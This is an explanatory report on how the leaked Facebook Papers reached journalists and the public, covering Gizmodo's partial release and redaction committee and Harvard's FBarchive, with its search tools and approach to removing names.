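# FBarchive and the public release of the Facebook Papers

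## What is FBarchive, and why were the Facebook Papers not public at first?

FBarchive is a searchable online collection of internal Facebook documents. The Public Interest Tech Lab (the Lab) at Harvard Kennedy School, founded and directed by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, built it and opened it to the public on October 18, 2023. The collection has roughly 20,000 images, which anyone can read after registering for a free account, according to *Introducing FBarchive*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Fortune (2023) reported that the Lab had given some researchers access starting in May 2023.

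The Facebook Papers are documents that Frances Haugen, then a product manager at Facebook, photographed and disclosed in 2021. Newspapers wrote about them for weeks that autumn, but hardly anyone outside newsrooms and government could read them until April 2022, when the technology news site Gizmodo began to publish some of them. The delay was partly due to the material, which was hard to search and full of private details, and partly due to decisions by Haugen, her advisers and the newsrooms they dealt with.

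### What Haugen copied

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. Her team, Civic Integrity, which the company had built up after the 2016 US election, dealt with the platform's effects on elections and public life. Facebook broke up the team in December 2020, though the company disputes this and says it spread the members across the firm to give them more influence. The breakup was the final straw for Haugen, according to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen’s Decision to Take on Facebook*. That same month she met Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal.

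Over the following months she searched Workplace, Facebook's internal discussion forum, which looks much like Facebook. She followed the careers of colleagues she admired in safety work, many of whom had left in frustration, and gathered their slide decks, research briefs and policy proposals, along with other things she came across. She photographed the documents with her phone (New America, *Meta's Missteps*, 2023). In spring 2021 the personnel department told her that she could not keep her job while living in Puerto Rico, where she had just moved. This gave her a deadline, and she left in May.

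Haugen and Horwitz discussed the leak on stage in late 2022, in a conversation published as *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On* (Hendrix, 2022). Haugen said she had wanted a historical record detailed enough to stand on its own. Her model was an academic who copied Soviet archives in the few years before Russia closed off the best parts again. So she had something like an archive in mind well before any university offered to host one. The leaked documents are still one employee's selection and lean towards the problems that Facebook's safety staff studied and argued about, so they are not a fair sample of the company's files.

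The collection contains some 20,000 screenshots, according to New America, or more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The counts differ because a single slide deck or discussion thread can span many screenshots.

The photographs were also hard to search. A computer cannot search the text in a picture until software has identified the letters, a process known as optical character recognition (OCR), and phone pictures of screens are hard to process this way. Bill Fitzgerald, in *Quick and Dirty OCR of Facebook Papers*, tried it on the files that Gizmodo later released. His program could not process every document cleanly and left stray characters in those it did process, but he found the output good enough for searching a large set of documents for keywords.

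### Who received which copy

In the summer of 2021, Haugen filed the unredacted version with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what listed companies tell their investors. It was part of a whistleblower complaint in which she alleged that Facebook had put profits before safety and hidden its research from investors and the public.

Haugen's lawyers removed the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees from the SEC filings before passing them to Congress. They were still doing this in late October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the ‘Facebook Papers’?* (2021). Members of Congress, and later journalists, therefore received the documents in instalments.

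The Wall Street Journal stood outside this chain. Haugen had given Horwitz the documents directly, and the paper began its series on September 13. On October 7 a communications firm working for her invited Horwitz, two of his editors and reporters from rival outlets to a video call. Ben Smith, then the media columnist of the New York Times, described it in a column that the Deccan Herald also carried. Haugen offered the group redacted copies, on condition that everyone hold their stories until a date the group would choose. The Journal's team left before the call ended. The others became the consortium, 17 American news organisations by the Los Angeles Times's count, with a separate group in Europe working from the same documents. (The Los Angeles Times lists the Journal among the 17, which is hard to square with Smith's account.)

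Accounts of how the consortium got its copies differ a little. Cameron and Wodinsky, in *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It’s a Lot*, write that the outlets obtained the redacted versions that Congress had received, and Gizmodo (2021) attributed its own access to members of a Senate subcommittee. Smith writes that Haugen offered the files herself. The Fine Print's *The End of the Facebook Papers Consortium* likewise says that her public relations firm, Bryson Gillette, coordinated the deliveries. These accounts can all be true, because they all concern the same files, the copies that her lawyers had redacted for Congress.

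The consortium's members had agreed to publish on Monday, October 25. The New York Times published an article the Friday before, based on documents it said it had obtained earlier, and NBC News followed. After the agreed date, the consortium let in more outlets. On October 26 it shut down the chat group its members had used to coordinate, which left them with a shared online folder and individual emails. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer recalled that the shutdown came about 20 minutes after the newest members had joined. By November, according to Gizmodo, about 300 journalists besides its own had access, most of them Western.

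Because the lawyers had redacted the names of junior staff, reporters could not ask those people for comment, as Cameron and Wodinsky pointed out. Horwitz, by contrast, could call former employees while reporting for the Journal and tell them he had already seen their work, which made it easier to get them talking.

Even after redaction, the documents were not fit for the public because they still contained private details about junior employees and about users who appeared in the company's studies and internal discussions. On October 28, Bryson Gillette told the consortium that it was pausing deliveries because of a problem with the names of lower-level employees, and that the files needed another pass. At that point, the only outside readers were professional journalists.

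### The argument for opening the papers

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, joined the consortium on October 25 and called for its end the next day, in Nieman Lab's *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it* (2021). More than 3.5 billion people used Facebook's apps every month, he wrote, and the documents explained decisions that affected them. As an example, he cited a file he had opened that Monday about an experiment in which Facebook almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of its users. He wanted members to spend less effort on their own stories and more on redacting documents and releasing them steadily, rather than all at once, until the consortium had no reason to exist. He suggested that volunteers and lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that represented Haugen, could help.

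He also noted that the group had no publication from outside North America and Europe. This was awkward because Haugen's main complaint was that Facebook neglected safety in poorer countries. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, had been trying to reach her since October 8 by email, Twitter and Facebook. Its executive editor, Vinod Jose, told The Fine Print that Facebook treated countries like India "as a laboratory", and that people had to scrutinise it globally. Alex Heath of The Verge, a member of the consortium, also saw the irony, though he was not sure that Haugen had picked the outlets herself. He would have preferred to post everything publicly, with proper redactions.

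Other critics thought that the arrangement produced poor journalism. CJR's *On the Facebook Papers media strategy* (2021), a round-up of the dispute, contrasted it with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which coordinates its members so that they do not all write the same story. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's head of security, mocked articles that relied on one slide title and two quotations from a 40-slide deck that nobody else could see. He had a point, because a reader who cannot open the deck cannot tell whether the quotations are typical of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a similar complaint that week, telling investors that the coverage used leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. People without access to the documents could not check his claim or the reporters' articles.

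In November 2021, scholars at New York University called for access to the documents in a Slate article, *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers*. They argued that much of the leak was research, and that judging what a study can and cannot show is a researcher's job. They did not know what kind of documents the papers were. The few public examples looked like slide summaries and staff discussions, and the scholars asked whether these were based on full reports with research designs and statistical appendices.

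Their main example was the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. News reports described how Facebook had relaxed its election safeguards after the vote and how employees blamed the platform for helping to stoke the riot. The scholars accepted that Facebook's role deserved scrutiny, but the reports did not establish how large it was. Cable channels had also spread false claims of voter fraud to large audiences, and a Harvard study had found that political elites and mass media led the spread of the fraud story, with social media in a secondary role. A serious account would have to separate these influences. The scholars made the same point about the well-being of teenage girls, which the coverage had tied to Facebook's Instagram but which also has many causes. They compared the leak to one in which a drug company's trial results went to journalists and officials but not to anyone in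 medicine.

This seems right, but only up to a point. If the leak held mostly summaries, scholars with full access to it could often have said that a claim was unproven but not settled it, because they would still have lacked the underlying data. The Slate article therefore also called for the release of the internal research behind the papers, and said it was unsustainable to depend on leaks for knowledge of what social media do to society. In *Nobody Can See Into Facebook* (2021), an article posted by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, another researcher said that Facebook had for years blocked outside studies of its platform, including work by the news organisation ProPublica and by New York University.

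### The case for caution

Privacy was the most concrete worry. The employees in the documents had written to colleagues on an internal forum, often bluntly, and had not chosen to join a public dispute with their employer. The users had even less to do with that dispute. The Slate article responded that universities already have review boards and secure systems for handling sensitive data about people. Those safeguards address the worry for approved researchers, who can promise to keep the files to themselves, but not for publication, because the general public can't be held to such a promise.

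Some documents also described how Facebook catches abuse. Gizmodo, which favoured release, warned against giving criminals and spies "a roadmap" around the controls that the company did have against propaganda. In a 2018 thread that New America later quoted, for example, staff discussed a possible link between political spammers in Macedonia and Russian information operations. One of them wrote that if such groups did not work together on Facebook's own services, the company could do almost nothing to prove the connection. Citizens have good reason to want to know that, but so does anyone planning such an operation. It is hard to say how much such an old remark would help an attacker, and nobody in the debate offered evidence on it.

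Kantrowitz himself raised two more concerns. He thought some documents touching on national security might need to stay private, temporarily or permanently. Publishers also risked legal liability by posting the files, though he believed careful redaction and "forward-thinking lawyers" could reduce that risk.

The people who raised these worries wanted someone to check each document before release, not to keep everything closed. But in October 2021 nobody had the staff to do this. Dell Cameron, a senior reporter at Gizmodo, told The Fine Print that only the writers and editors already covering the leak were available, and that they were trying to report on the documents and check them at the same time.

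### Haugen's own reasons

New America says Haugen entrusted the files to only a select group of reporters because the material was hard to search and contained employees' personal information. Those concerns may well have influenced her lawyers, but she gave a different reason on stage with Horwitz.

By her account, she had wanted outlets in other languages to have the documents from the beginning. The plan was for the Journal to have the exclusive in English while an international consortium covered other languages. But in July 2021 her partner suffered a serious head injury, which occupied her for the next month, and talks about the other outlets had barely begun when the Journal was ready to publish. After she went public, her press team warned her that the news organisations she had left out would focus their coverage on her unless she gave them access. She says the consortium of October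 2021 was therefore a hurried effort to widen access, partly to protect her.

Horwitz further complicated the privacy explanation by saying that Haugen had given the Journal permission to publish the documents in full, but that the paper did not want to. Neither of them explained why, or said whether "in full" would have included the names.

Haugen presented the limits as temporary. She told Smith in October 2021 that she planned to share the papers with academics and with publications in India and parts of the Middle East. Her lawyer Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, said soon afterwards that the plan was to get the papers everywhere Facebook was affecting people. A year later, with FBarchive still closed to the public, Haugen wished Sweeney luck with it from the stage.

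Gizmodo's reporters had already decided on their own to share material with a few news organisations in India, South America, the Middle East and North Africa. In November 2021, the site announced that it would prepare as many of the papers as it could for public release, with guidance from a group of outside experts.

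## What did Gizmodo publish, and how did it decide what to withhold?

Between April 2022 and June 2023, Gizmodo put roughly 180 of the Facebook Papers online as PDF files, about one document in seven. It had told readers in October 2021 that it would release everything it could, as fast as it could. That month, its article *The Climate Denial Is Coming From Inside Facebook’s House* linked to one complete document, a 2019 staff discussion about whether Facebook had a policy on climate denial, but the rest had to wait for a review.

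### The committee and its two tests

Gizmodo named six outside experts in its announcement of November 22, 2021. Daniel Kahn Gillmor was a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, and Pri Bengani studied digital media at Columbia University. Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar at Marquette University, already ran an archive of Mark Zuckerberg's public statements. Damon McCoy and Laura Edelson were computer security researchers at New York University, and Edelson also studied political misinformation. Ethan Zuckerman directed a programme on public-interest internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

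The committee advised and monitored, while Gizmodo remained the publisher. Its first decision was to require a local expert for any document focused on another country, according to the original announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Gizmodo Is Making the Facebook Papers Public*. Finding and vetting these experts was one of the committee's main jobs. Gizmodo did not explain the rule, but an American reviewer could easily miss that a place name or nickname reveals someone's identity.

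Gizmodo gave two reasons for withholding material. Private details about junior staff and users remained even after the lawyers' redaction, and publication could help people evade Facebook's controls on, for example, sex trafficking, disinformation and voter manipulation. In the announcement, Gizmodo treated the second as the bigger reason for extra review. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, May 2022) reported that security experts had warned against publishing some of the documents because they described moderation in such detail.

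Cameron and colleagues wrote in Gizmodo's directory of the papers that the risks of publishing outweighed the value, referring to the private details of employees and users. They also wrote that they wanted to release as many documents as they responsibly could. A news item from NYU's engineering school wrongly suggests that the committee found the whole release too risky and settled for a list of what was already public.

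Both tests leave a lot to judgment, and Gizmodo seldom explained individual decisions. For example, it published parts two, four and five of a series of notes on how Facebook ranks posts. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, says Gizmodo left out parts one and three because they contained "sensitive information about Meta". This explanation does not clearly match either test. The missing notes may have described something that spammers could exploit, or ordinary business secrets. The directory has no list of withheld documents, so readers can tell that these two are missing only because the notes are numbered.

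In its article on the Covid-19 papers, Gizmodo cited an internal study that had found at least 913 anti-vaccine groups with 1.7 million members. It did not release the study with the other papers or explain why. Readers had to rely on Gizmodo's description of the study, just as they had to rely on reporters' descriptions of documents in 2021.

When the project was announced, one Slashdot commenter predicted a cherry-picked release and argued that the only ethical choice was to publish everything or nothing. Another replied that some data, such as bank details, should never be published. The second commenter was right, but the worry about cherry-picking is harder to dismiss. The committee could prevent a careless disclosure, but having a committee does not let outsiders check what Gizmodo left out.

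### Why the easiest documents came first

Gizmodo said in November 2021 that it was eager to get started, so its first release would probably consist of documents that needed the fewest redactions. This was sensible for a small newsroom, but the choice mattered more than expected because the releases stopped with most of the papers still unpublished.

A staff debate about the purpose of News Feed needs little redaction once the names are removed. A file on how Facebook detects traffickers needs far more work, and one about politics in another country also needs a local reviewer. If Gizmodo kept to its plan, the published set therefore has too much general research and discussion and too little about enforcement methods and places outside the United States. But Cameron and colleagues also considered importance, writing that they chose ranking as the second topic, after the 2020 election, because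 they thought it mattered so much for understanding Facebook's effects.

The papers Gizmodo published are a selection from the documents Haugen chose to photograph. They can show that someone at Facebook knew or argued something, but they are poor evidence of how common that view was in the company, or even in the rest of the leak.

### How much came out

Gizmodo kept a changelog at the foot of its directory, which gives the following totals.

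| Date in changelog | Main subjects | Documents | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| April 18, 2022 | 2020 election, Trump, January 6 | 28 | 28 |
| May 2, 2022 | Ranking | 37 | 65 |
| May 19, 2022 | Hate speech, ads, civic integrity, polarization | 16 | 81 |
| October 18, 2022 | Climate, News Feed, elections, ranking | 34 | 115 |
| January 12, 2023 | Covid-19 | 18 | 133 |
| February 14, 2023 | Children and teenagers | 16 | 149 |
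| February 27, 2023 | Content enforcement | 12 | 161 |
| April 6, 2023 | Civic integrity, content enforcement | 8 | 169 |
| June 15, 2023 | Polarization | 11 | 180 |

The 180 documents are just under 14% of the "more than 1,300" in the leak. The directory lists about 190 titles, which would be somewhat under 15%. The two counts differ partly because Gizmodo released eight News Feed papers on May 16, 2022 without logging them under that date. Two of the election titles are also nearly identical and may be the same document.

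Gizmodo probably published about the same share of the leak's pages as of its documents, at least at the start. It had published more than 1,000 pages by May 2, 2022, according to *7 Things We Learned From the Facebook Papers* (2022). That is an average of at least 15 pages for each of the first 65 documents, about the same as for the whole leak, which has some 20,000 screenshots and 1,300 documents.

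The dates in the changelog are less reliable than the totals. The climate papers appear under October 2022, but ArnoldIT's *More Facebook Papers* (2022), a blog post from June 20, discussed their release. Gizmodo's article also counted 18 climate papers, compared with 16 in the changelog. The Covid-19 papers are dated October 20, 2022 in their own article, almost three months before their changelog entry. The entry for May 19, 2022 may be a mistake for 2023, since Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin did not mention hate speech, its main subject, when they listed the subjects of their earlier releases in *How Meta Failed to Fight Against American Climate Denial*.

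Gizmodo had planned a much larger release. In April 2022 it described its first 28 documents as the start of "hundreds to come", and Popular Science's *Curious about what's in 'The Facebook Papers'?* said a new set would follow every week. The changelog has only nine entries in 14 months. As of August 2026, Gizmodo had logged nothing after June 15, 2023, though it still invited readers to check the page for updates.

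Gizmodo's directory page links to PDFs on a cloud storage service, according to TweakTown's *Documents from 'The Facebook Papers' are now online for you to read* (2022). The files could therefore disappear while the list of titles stays online, so saving a copy is safer for anyone who wants to rely on a document.

### What the originals add to the news stories

The papers on "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) are a good test, because reporters had covered the subject well before Gizmodo released anything. Facebook introduced MSI in January 2018 as a new way of scoring posts for News Feed, and said it would favour friends and family over viral news and videos. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN story from October 2021, Metz reported the points that Facebook first gave each kind of response. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a "significant"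 comment (at least five words or so) 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the person responding was to the poster, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, went further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He combined Facebook's public descriptions with low-level details from Haugen's documents to work out how the system used these points. In simplified form, his account is:

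$$\text{score} = \text{closeness} \times \sum_{\text{responses}} \text{points} \times \text{predicted probability}$$

For every post that a user might see, a machine-learning model predicts how likely that user is to like it, comment on it or respond in another way. The system multiplies each probability by the points for that response, adds up the results and adjusts the sum for closeness. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment. The like adds 0.1 to the score (0.10 × 1) and the comment adds 0.3 (0.01 × 30). Because the comment adds more despite being less likely, a post that provokes a few people into arguing can outrank one that many people would like without commenting.

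Narayanan also inferred from the closeness figure that Facebook's engineers were deliberately favouring friends and family, even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement. If Facebook had wanted only engagement, it would not have needed to set the figure by hand, because the model could have learned whose posts each user responds to. He agreed, though, that MSI ended up spreading more divisive posts. Readers need the working details to make inferences like his, and a news story rarely has room for all of them.

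Gizmodo's MSI files also show the arguments over the formula. They include surveys of users after the 2018 change, a test of giving angry reactions less weight, and a discussion of whether a sticker posted as a comment should count for less. Metz had reported that Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to 1.5 points and then, in 2020, to zero, after staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

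Reading the original document can also correct the impression a headline gives. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee answered "Probably". The employee wrote that people used Facebook less as soon as the company turned ranking off, but that ranking also made weak friendships almost effortless, because users rarely see posts from people they share no interests with. The employee argued that users therefore add more friends and share fewer personal things, and that bad content can travel further. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

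Gizmodo's list summed up this document as "sometimes, for some people". In what seems to be an item about the same presentation, Gizmodo used the headline *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* and added that they "conclude it might not be". This is more negative than "Probably", and it presents one employee's argument as a shared conclusion. Anyone can open the file and see the difference, which is the kind of checking that Alex Stamos's complaint about quotations from unseen slide decks had called for.

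Readers can also compare documents. "What Happens If We Delete Ranked Feed?" describes an experiment, probably the one Alex Kantrowitz had cited in 2021, in which researchers switched some users to a chronological feed. These users saw more posts, and advertising revenue rose. The author guessed that they were scrolling in frustration, or that duller posts gave them less reason to click away. This result seems to conflict with the claim in "Is Ranking Good?" that usage drops without ranking, at least if usage means the number of posts seen. A reporter who had only one of the two files could have confidently written that removing ranking raises usage, or that it lowers it, depending on the file.

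Sometimes publishing the documents just lets readers check a story that was probably right. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) explained why Facebook had kept recommending political groups after promising to stop. The company judged whether a group was political by its last seven days of posts, so a group that didn't post about politics for a week could return to the recommendations. Such turnover accounted for almost 90% of the views that Facebook counted while investigating the failure. Gizmodo's first batch included an internal progress report on the problem and the write-up that followed. Researchers can now look in these documents for how Facebook counted those views.

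The files have practical limits, too. Gizmodo admitted that some of the photographed pages were hard to read.

### Documents about other countries

Gizmodo devoted no batch to a country other than the United States, and the directory has no section for one. A few of the published papers deal with other places. One announced a ranking experiment meant to reduce inflammatory posts in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. In another, an employee warned that Facebook's restrictions were falling disproportionately on posts about Palestine. The Covid-19 batch includes a short discussion of misinformation that an Indian celebrity posted on Instagram.

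The directory also lists "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change". This is probably the April 2019 note that Metz had described, in which European parties told Facebook that MSI had pushed them towards negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

In the articles that accompanied the ranking and Covid-19 papers, Gizmodo did not say whether local experts had reviewed the papers about other countries. Requiring that review was a good safeguard, but it made those papers slower and more expensive to prepare, which may be why Gizmodo published so few. This gap is serious because one of Haugen's complaints was that Facebook neglected safety in poorer countries. Readers who wanted to check this against the originals would have found little in Gizmodo's release.

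### Meta's response

Meta said very little about the releases. It declined to comment on the first, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin reported in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About Donald Trump, the 2020 Election*. With the third batch, Gizmodo challenged the company's denial, made after the 2016 election, that it had built and then withheld News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party. Gizmodo pointed to a 2019 post in which an employee wrote that the company had blocked an update favouring high-quality news, mainly over policy concerns that stemmed from accusations of anti-conservative bias. When Gizmodo asked about the discrepancy in 2022, a spokesperson declined to comment. Meta answered questions about the climate papers with a link to a 2021 blog post and declined to comment on the Covid-19 papers.

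The company had said more in 2021, when reporters asked about particular claims. A spokeswoman told CNN, for instance, that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. Kantrowitz had worried about the legal risk of posting the files, but Gizmodo's articles on these batches mention no legal threat from Meta.

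## What does FBarchive contain, and how does it protect people named in it?

FBarchive holds roughly 20,000 images, about as many as New America counted in the whole leak, so it seems to cover all or nearly all of the Facebook Papers. Gizmodo published about 14% of the documents. The material dates from 2016 onwards and includes chat threads and research, according to a guide on GIJN that Clark Merrefield wrote for The Journalist's Resource. That publication belongs to the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard Kennedy School that helped create the archive, so the guide is useful on how the tools work but is not an independent review.

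### How many documents it holds

Sources agree on the number of images but not on the number of documents. Merrefield counts "more than 800". Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023) quotes the project's history page as giving "more than 2,000 PDF files". Whistleblower Aid wrote this complaint for Joan Donovan, who directed the Technology and Social Change project (TASC) at the Shorenstein Center and worked on the archive in its early stages. Harvard Kennedy School's *Statement by HKS on recent news concerning allegations against the Kennedy School* refers only to "thousands" of documents. Gizmodo reported that the leak contained more than 1,300.

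No source reconciles these figures. The average would be 25 images per document if there were 800 documents, but 10 if there were 2,000. The most likely explanation is that people counted different things. The figure on the history page is a count of the PDF files that the Lab received, and a long document may have arrived as several files.

The Lab may also treat a bundle of papers as one document. Mirza, in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from Harvard Kennedy School, cites an FBarchive document called "Teen Mental Health SEC Disclosure Set 2, Part 1". The title suggests that it is part of the evidence Haugen's lawyers sent to the SEC, and Mirza uses it as a source for test results, staff recommendations and launch plans. Someone else could easily count those as several documents, so the number of images is a safer measure for comparing FBarchive with other releases.

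### How a search works

New users sign up with a username and password on MyDataCan, another of the Lab's platforms. People at Harvard can use their university ID instead. Whistleblower Aid complained that only a "limited number of people who had credentials" could get in on opening day, but according to Merrefield, anyone could create credentials for free.

Users mainly explore the archive through a search bar that accepts Boolean queries, in which "and", "or" and "not" widen or narrow the results. For example, a reporter interested in teenagers and body image could search for "body image" and "teen", then exclude a term that keeps bringing up irrelevant results. Merrefield suggests broad terms such as "drug cartels" for people who first want a sense of what the archive contains. Searching for several related terms is a sensible precaution, because the search presumably relies on optical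 character recognition and will miss words that the software misread.

Facebook's staff used many internal terms, and Sweeney's team wrote a glossary to explain them. For instance, it defines the "audience problem" as the company's name for a years-long decline in the number of posts on Facebook. An outsider could otherwise take the phrase to mean a loss of viewers. The Lab also compiled indices of topics and subjects.

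Users can bookmark documents and images and add their own tags. A journalist might tag every relevant page "bodyimage" and return to the set later. Each document and image has a permanent reference, which TASC contributed. Mirza's citation includes this reference, an edition name ("Green Edition") and the date of viewing, so another researcher with an account can look up the same file. This improves on 2021, when reporters quoted slide decks their readers could not find.

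### Whose names the Lab removes

The Lab removes the names of people who would probably expect privacy. Merrefield gives the example of a software engineer outside top management. The Lab keeps the names of public figures, including senior executives, politicians and celebrities, and users can search for those names.

New America described a thread in which Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, asked staff what was slowing them down. One worker replied that something always had to fail before anyone took an interest in fixing it, "because we reward heroes more" than the people who prevent crises. Nearly 900 colleagues liked the reply. New America named Schroepfer but not the worker, in line with the Lab's rule. Even without the worker's name, readers can see that the complaint reached a senior executive and that many employees agreed with it.

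The first round of redaction was probably not perfect. Before the launch, Meta asked for more than 800 further redactions and the team made about 160, according to *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook* (Bajak, 2023). Nearly all of these removed the names of junior employees or outsiders. Some may have been borderline cases rather than oversights, and 160 is few for 20,000 images.

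### Why removing a name may not be enough

Re-identification means working out who a person is from the details left after their name is removed. For example, an unnamed engineer on a small team might post that today is her last day. The post's date and the team's name may leave only a few candidates, and a public career profile showing that one of them changed jobs that month could identify her. If a newspaper had already quoted the post and named its author, a reader could find her name by searching for the quotation.

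Sweeney is well known for demonstrating this problem. In the 1990s she took hospital data from which Massachusetts had removed the names, matched it with a voter list and found the medical records of the state's governor, William Weld. She needed only his ZIP code, date of birth and sex. She later estimated that these three facts were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

She also helped develop a safeguard called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider could look up. If k is 5, someone who knows a person's ZIP code, birth date and sex cannot narrow the search to fewer than five rows. The publisher achieves this by making details vaguer, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a date, or by leaving out unusual rows.

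No published account says that FBarchive uses k-anonymity, and the method would suit it poorly. A staff discussion has no columns of data to make less specific, and almost every long post is unique. Making dates and job titles vaguer would also make the archive less useful for studying when and why Facebook made its decisions, which is partly why the Lab built it. In a March 2023 email that Whistleblower Aid quotes, Sweeney wrote that the Lab owned intellectual property in its "redaction strategy". The strategy may therefore go beyond removing names, but she did not describe it.

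The redactions cannot hide an employee from Meta, which has the originals, and former colleagues may remember who wrote a popular post. They are more useful against strangers, such as someone who wants to harass an employee over an unpopular opinion. The login probably helps here too, because ordinary search engines cannot normally index pages behind one. But the archive's own search tool makes it easier for historians and harassers alike to collect scattered remarks about one team or incident.

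### The case of Sophie Zhang

One of the documents is a farewell memo of nearly 7,000 words by Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who left Facebook in 2020. According to New America, she claimed to be the main employee responsible for finding and fighting government-backed influence operations, on top of her core duties. She wrote that she had made "decisions that affected national presidents". Facebook turned down her request for more help, citing a lack of resources.

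She was not a senior executive, so her job alone would put her among the people whose names the Lab removes. But she had since gone public as a whistleblower, so she could not reasonably expect her authorship of the memo to stay private. From Merrefield's description of the rule, it is unclear whether the Lab should judge her by her position when she wrote the memo or by her public role when the archive opened.

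New America's article names her, but FBarchive's copy of the memo may not, since the writer could have recognised the memo, which was already well known. Removing her name would do little to protect her privacy, because a reader could probably find her within minutes by searching the web for her job, her departure date and the line about presidents. It would also make the memo harder to assess, because readers could not easily compare it with her later statements.

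Keeping her name therefore seems better, but that would not justify naming any junior colleagues she mentions, because they did not go public with her.

### The board, the stages and the cost

According to Sweeney's emails, a Privacy and Safety Board discussed what FBarchive should contain and do, and decided to keep commentary off the site. Anyone, including the Lab's own staff, could write papers, hold workshops or make podcasts about the documents, but not in FBarchive's name, and the site would not publish summaries. Sweeney wrote in March 2023 that this seemed the "simplest and cleanest" way to stop Facebook and others from thinking the project had a grievance or an agenda. The Board planned to review the rules near the launch. In June she wrote that commentary was still separate.

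This policy is reasonable, given that the Lab expects attacks on the archive's neutrality, but it leaves newcomers with 20,000 images and no introduction to the most important ones. It also can't remove the Lab's judgment entirely, because someone had to choose the index headings and write the glossary.

Whistleblower Aid's excerpts do not name the Board's members or describe any specific redaction decision. Gizmodo named its six advisers when it announced its project, so outsiders could at least judge their expertise.

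The site went through two test versions, alpha and beta, before the public launch. In early June 2023 several versions were running at once, along with a public landing page called the "curtain page". Mirza had already viewed a document on May 15, and the Lab had scheduled an introduction to the platform for June 9. The public launch took longer than expected. Sweeney had written in March that the team was "near the end now (at last!)", and New America announced a launch for later that summer, but the site didn't open to the public until October 18.

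Sweeney said the Lab had spent nearly $1 million in "people and resources" by June 2, 2023. That is about $50 per image, though the money also paid for the platform's design. She was explaining to Donovan that the Lab had contributed far more than anyone else, so she had some reason to stress the figure. Still, a figure of that size is plausible for software development and nearly two years of work on sensitive files, and it helps explain why Gizmodo's small team got through so much less.

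### How it compares with Gizmodo's release

| | FBarchive | Gizmodo |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 20,000 images, apparently all or most of the leak | About 180 documents |
| Access | Free account | Open links to PDF files |
| Search | Boolean search across the collection, with tags and indices | A list of titles by topic |
| Names | Removes those of people likely to expect privacy | Removes private details of junior staff and users |
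| Facebook's enforcement methods | No published rule | Withholds some documents that could help people evade controls |
| Other countries | At least 95 appear in the documents | A few documents, no separate section |
| Guidance | Glossary, but no summaries or commentary | Short summaries and news articles |

FBarchive is much better than Gizmodo's directory for finding out whether a remark was typical or how an argument developed over several years. Gizmodo's files are easier to share because readers can open a link without registering, so its directory is the better place to start when looking for a single document to show a wide audience.

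Gizmodo and FBarchive seem to have treated security differently. Gizmodo held back some descriptions of moderation in case they helped criminals or propagandists. GIJN's guide to FBarchive mentions only the removal of names. Using the site before it opened, New America found several documents from 2020 that called Facebook's ability to detect misinformation and foreign intelligence operations on Instagram "still nascent". The Lab could have removed such passages later, but there is no report that it did. By October 2023 these descriptions were about three years old, so they were less useful to an attacker, though perhaps not useless.

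FBarchive fills much of the gap that Gizmodo left in coverage of countries outside the United States. The figure of 95 countries may overstate this coverage, because a single mention in a slide deck could be enough to put a country on the list. Gizmodo required a local expert to review documents about other countries, but neither Merrefield nor Sweeney, in the quoted emails, mentions a similar step at the Lab. Without such a review, the Lab might remove an unfamiliar politician's name, even though its rule is to leave politicians' names visible.

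Publishing the same document twice creates a further risk. If one version hides a job title but shows a date, and the other does the reverse, a reader can compare them and learn both. The Lab could not recall the PDFs that Gizmodo had already released, so its redactions to those documents cannot hide anything that Gizmodo's versions show.

### What people have found in it

New America published one of the first analyses in June 2023, four months before the archive opened. Sweeney's emails list the think tank as a direct contributor to the public version, so its article partly introduced a project it had helped with.

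The archive's most useful finding is about moderation outside the United States, where, according to a 2021 slideshow, "most of our integrity systems" worked much less well. The slides attributed this to limited adaptation to local conditions, a lack of classifiers (software that sorts posts by type) for languages other than English, and too few people to help. Other documents listed Ethiopia and Myanmar as high-risk places where the company struggled to detect speech that fuelled violence. The company's own assessment therefore supports Haugen's complaint that it neglected poorer countries.

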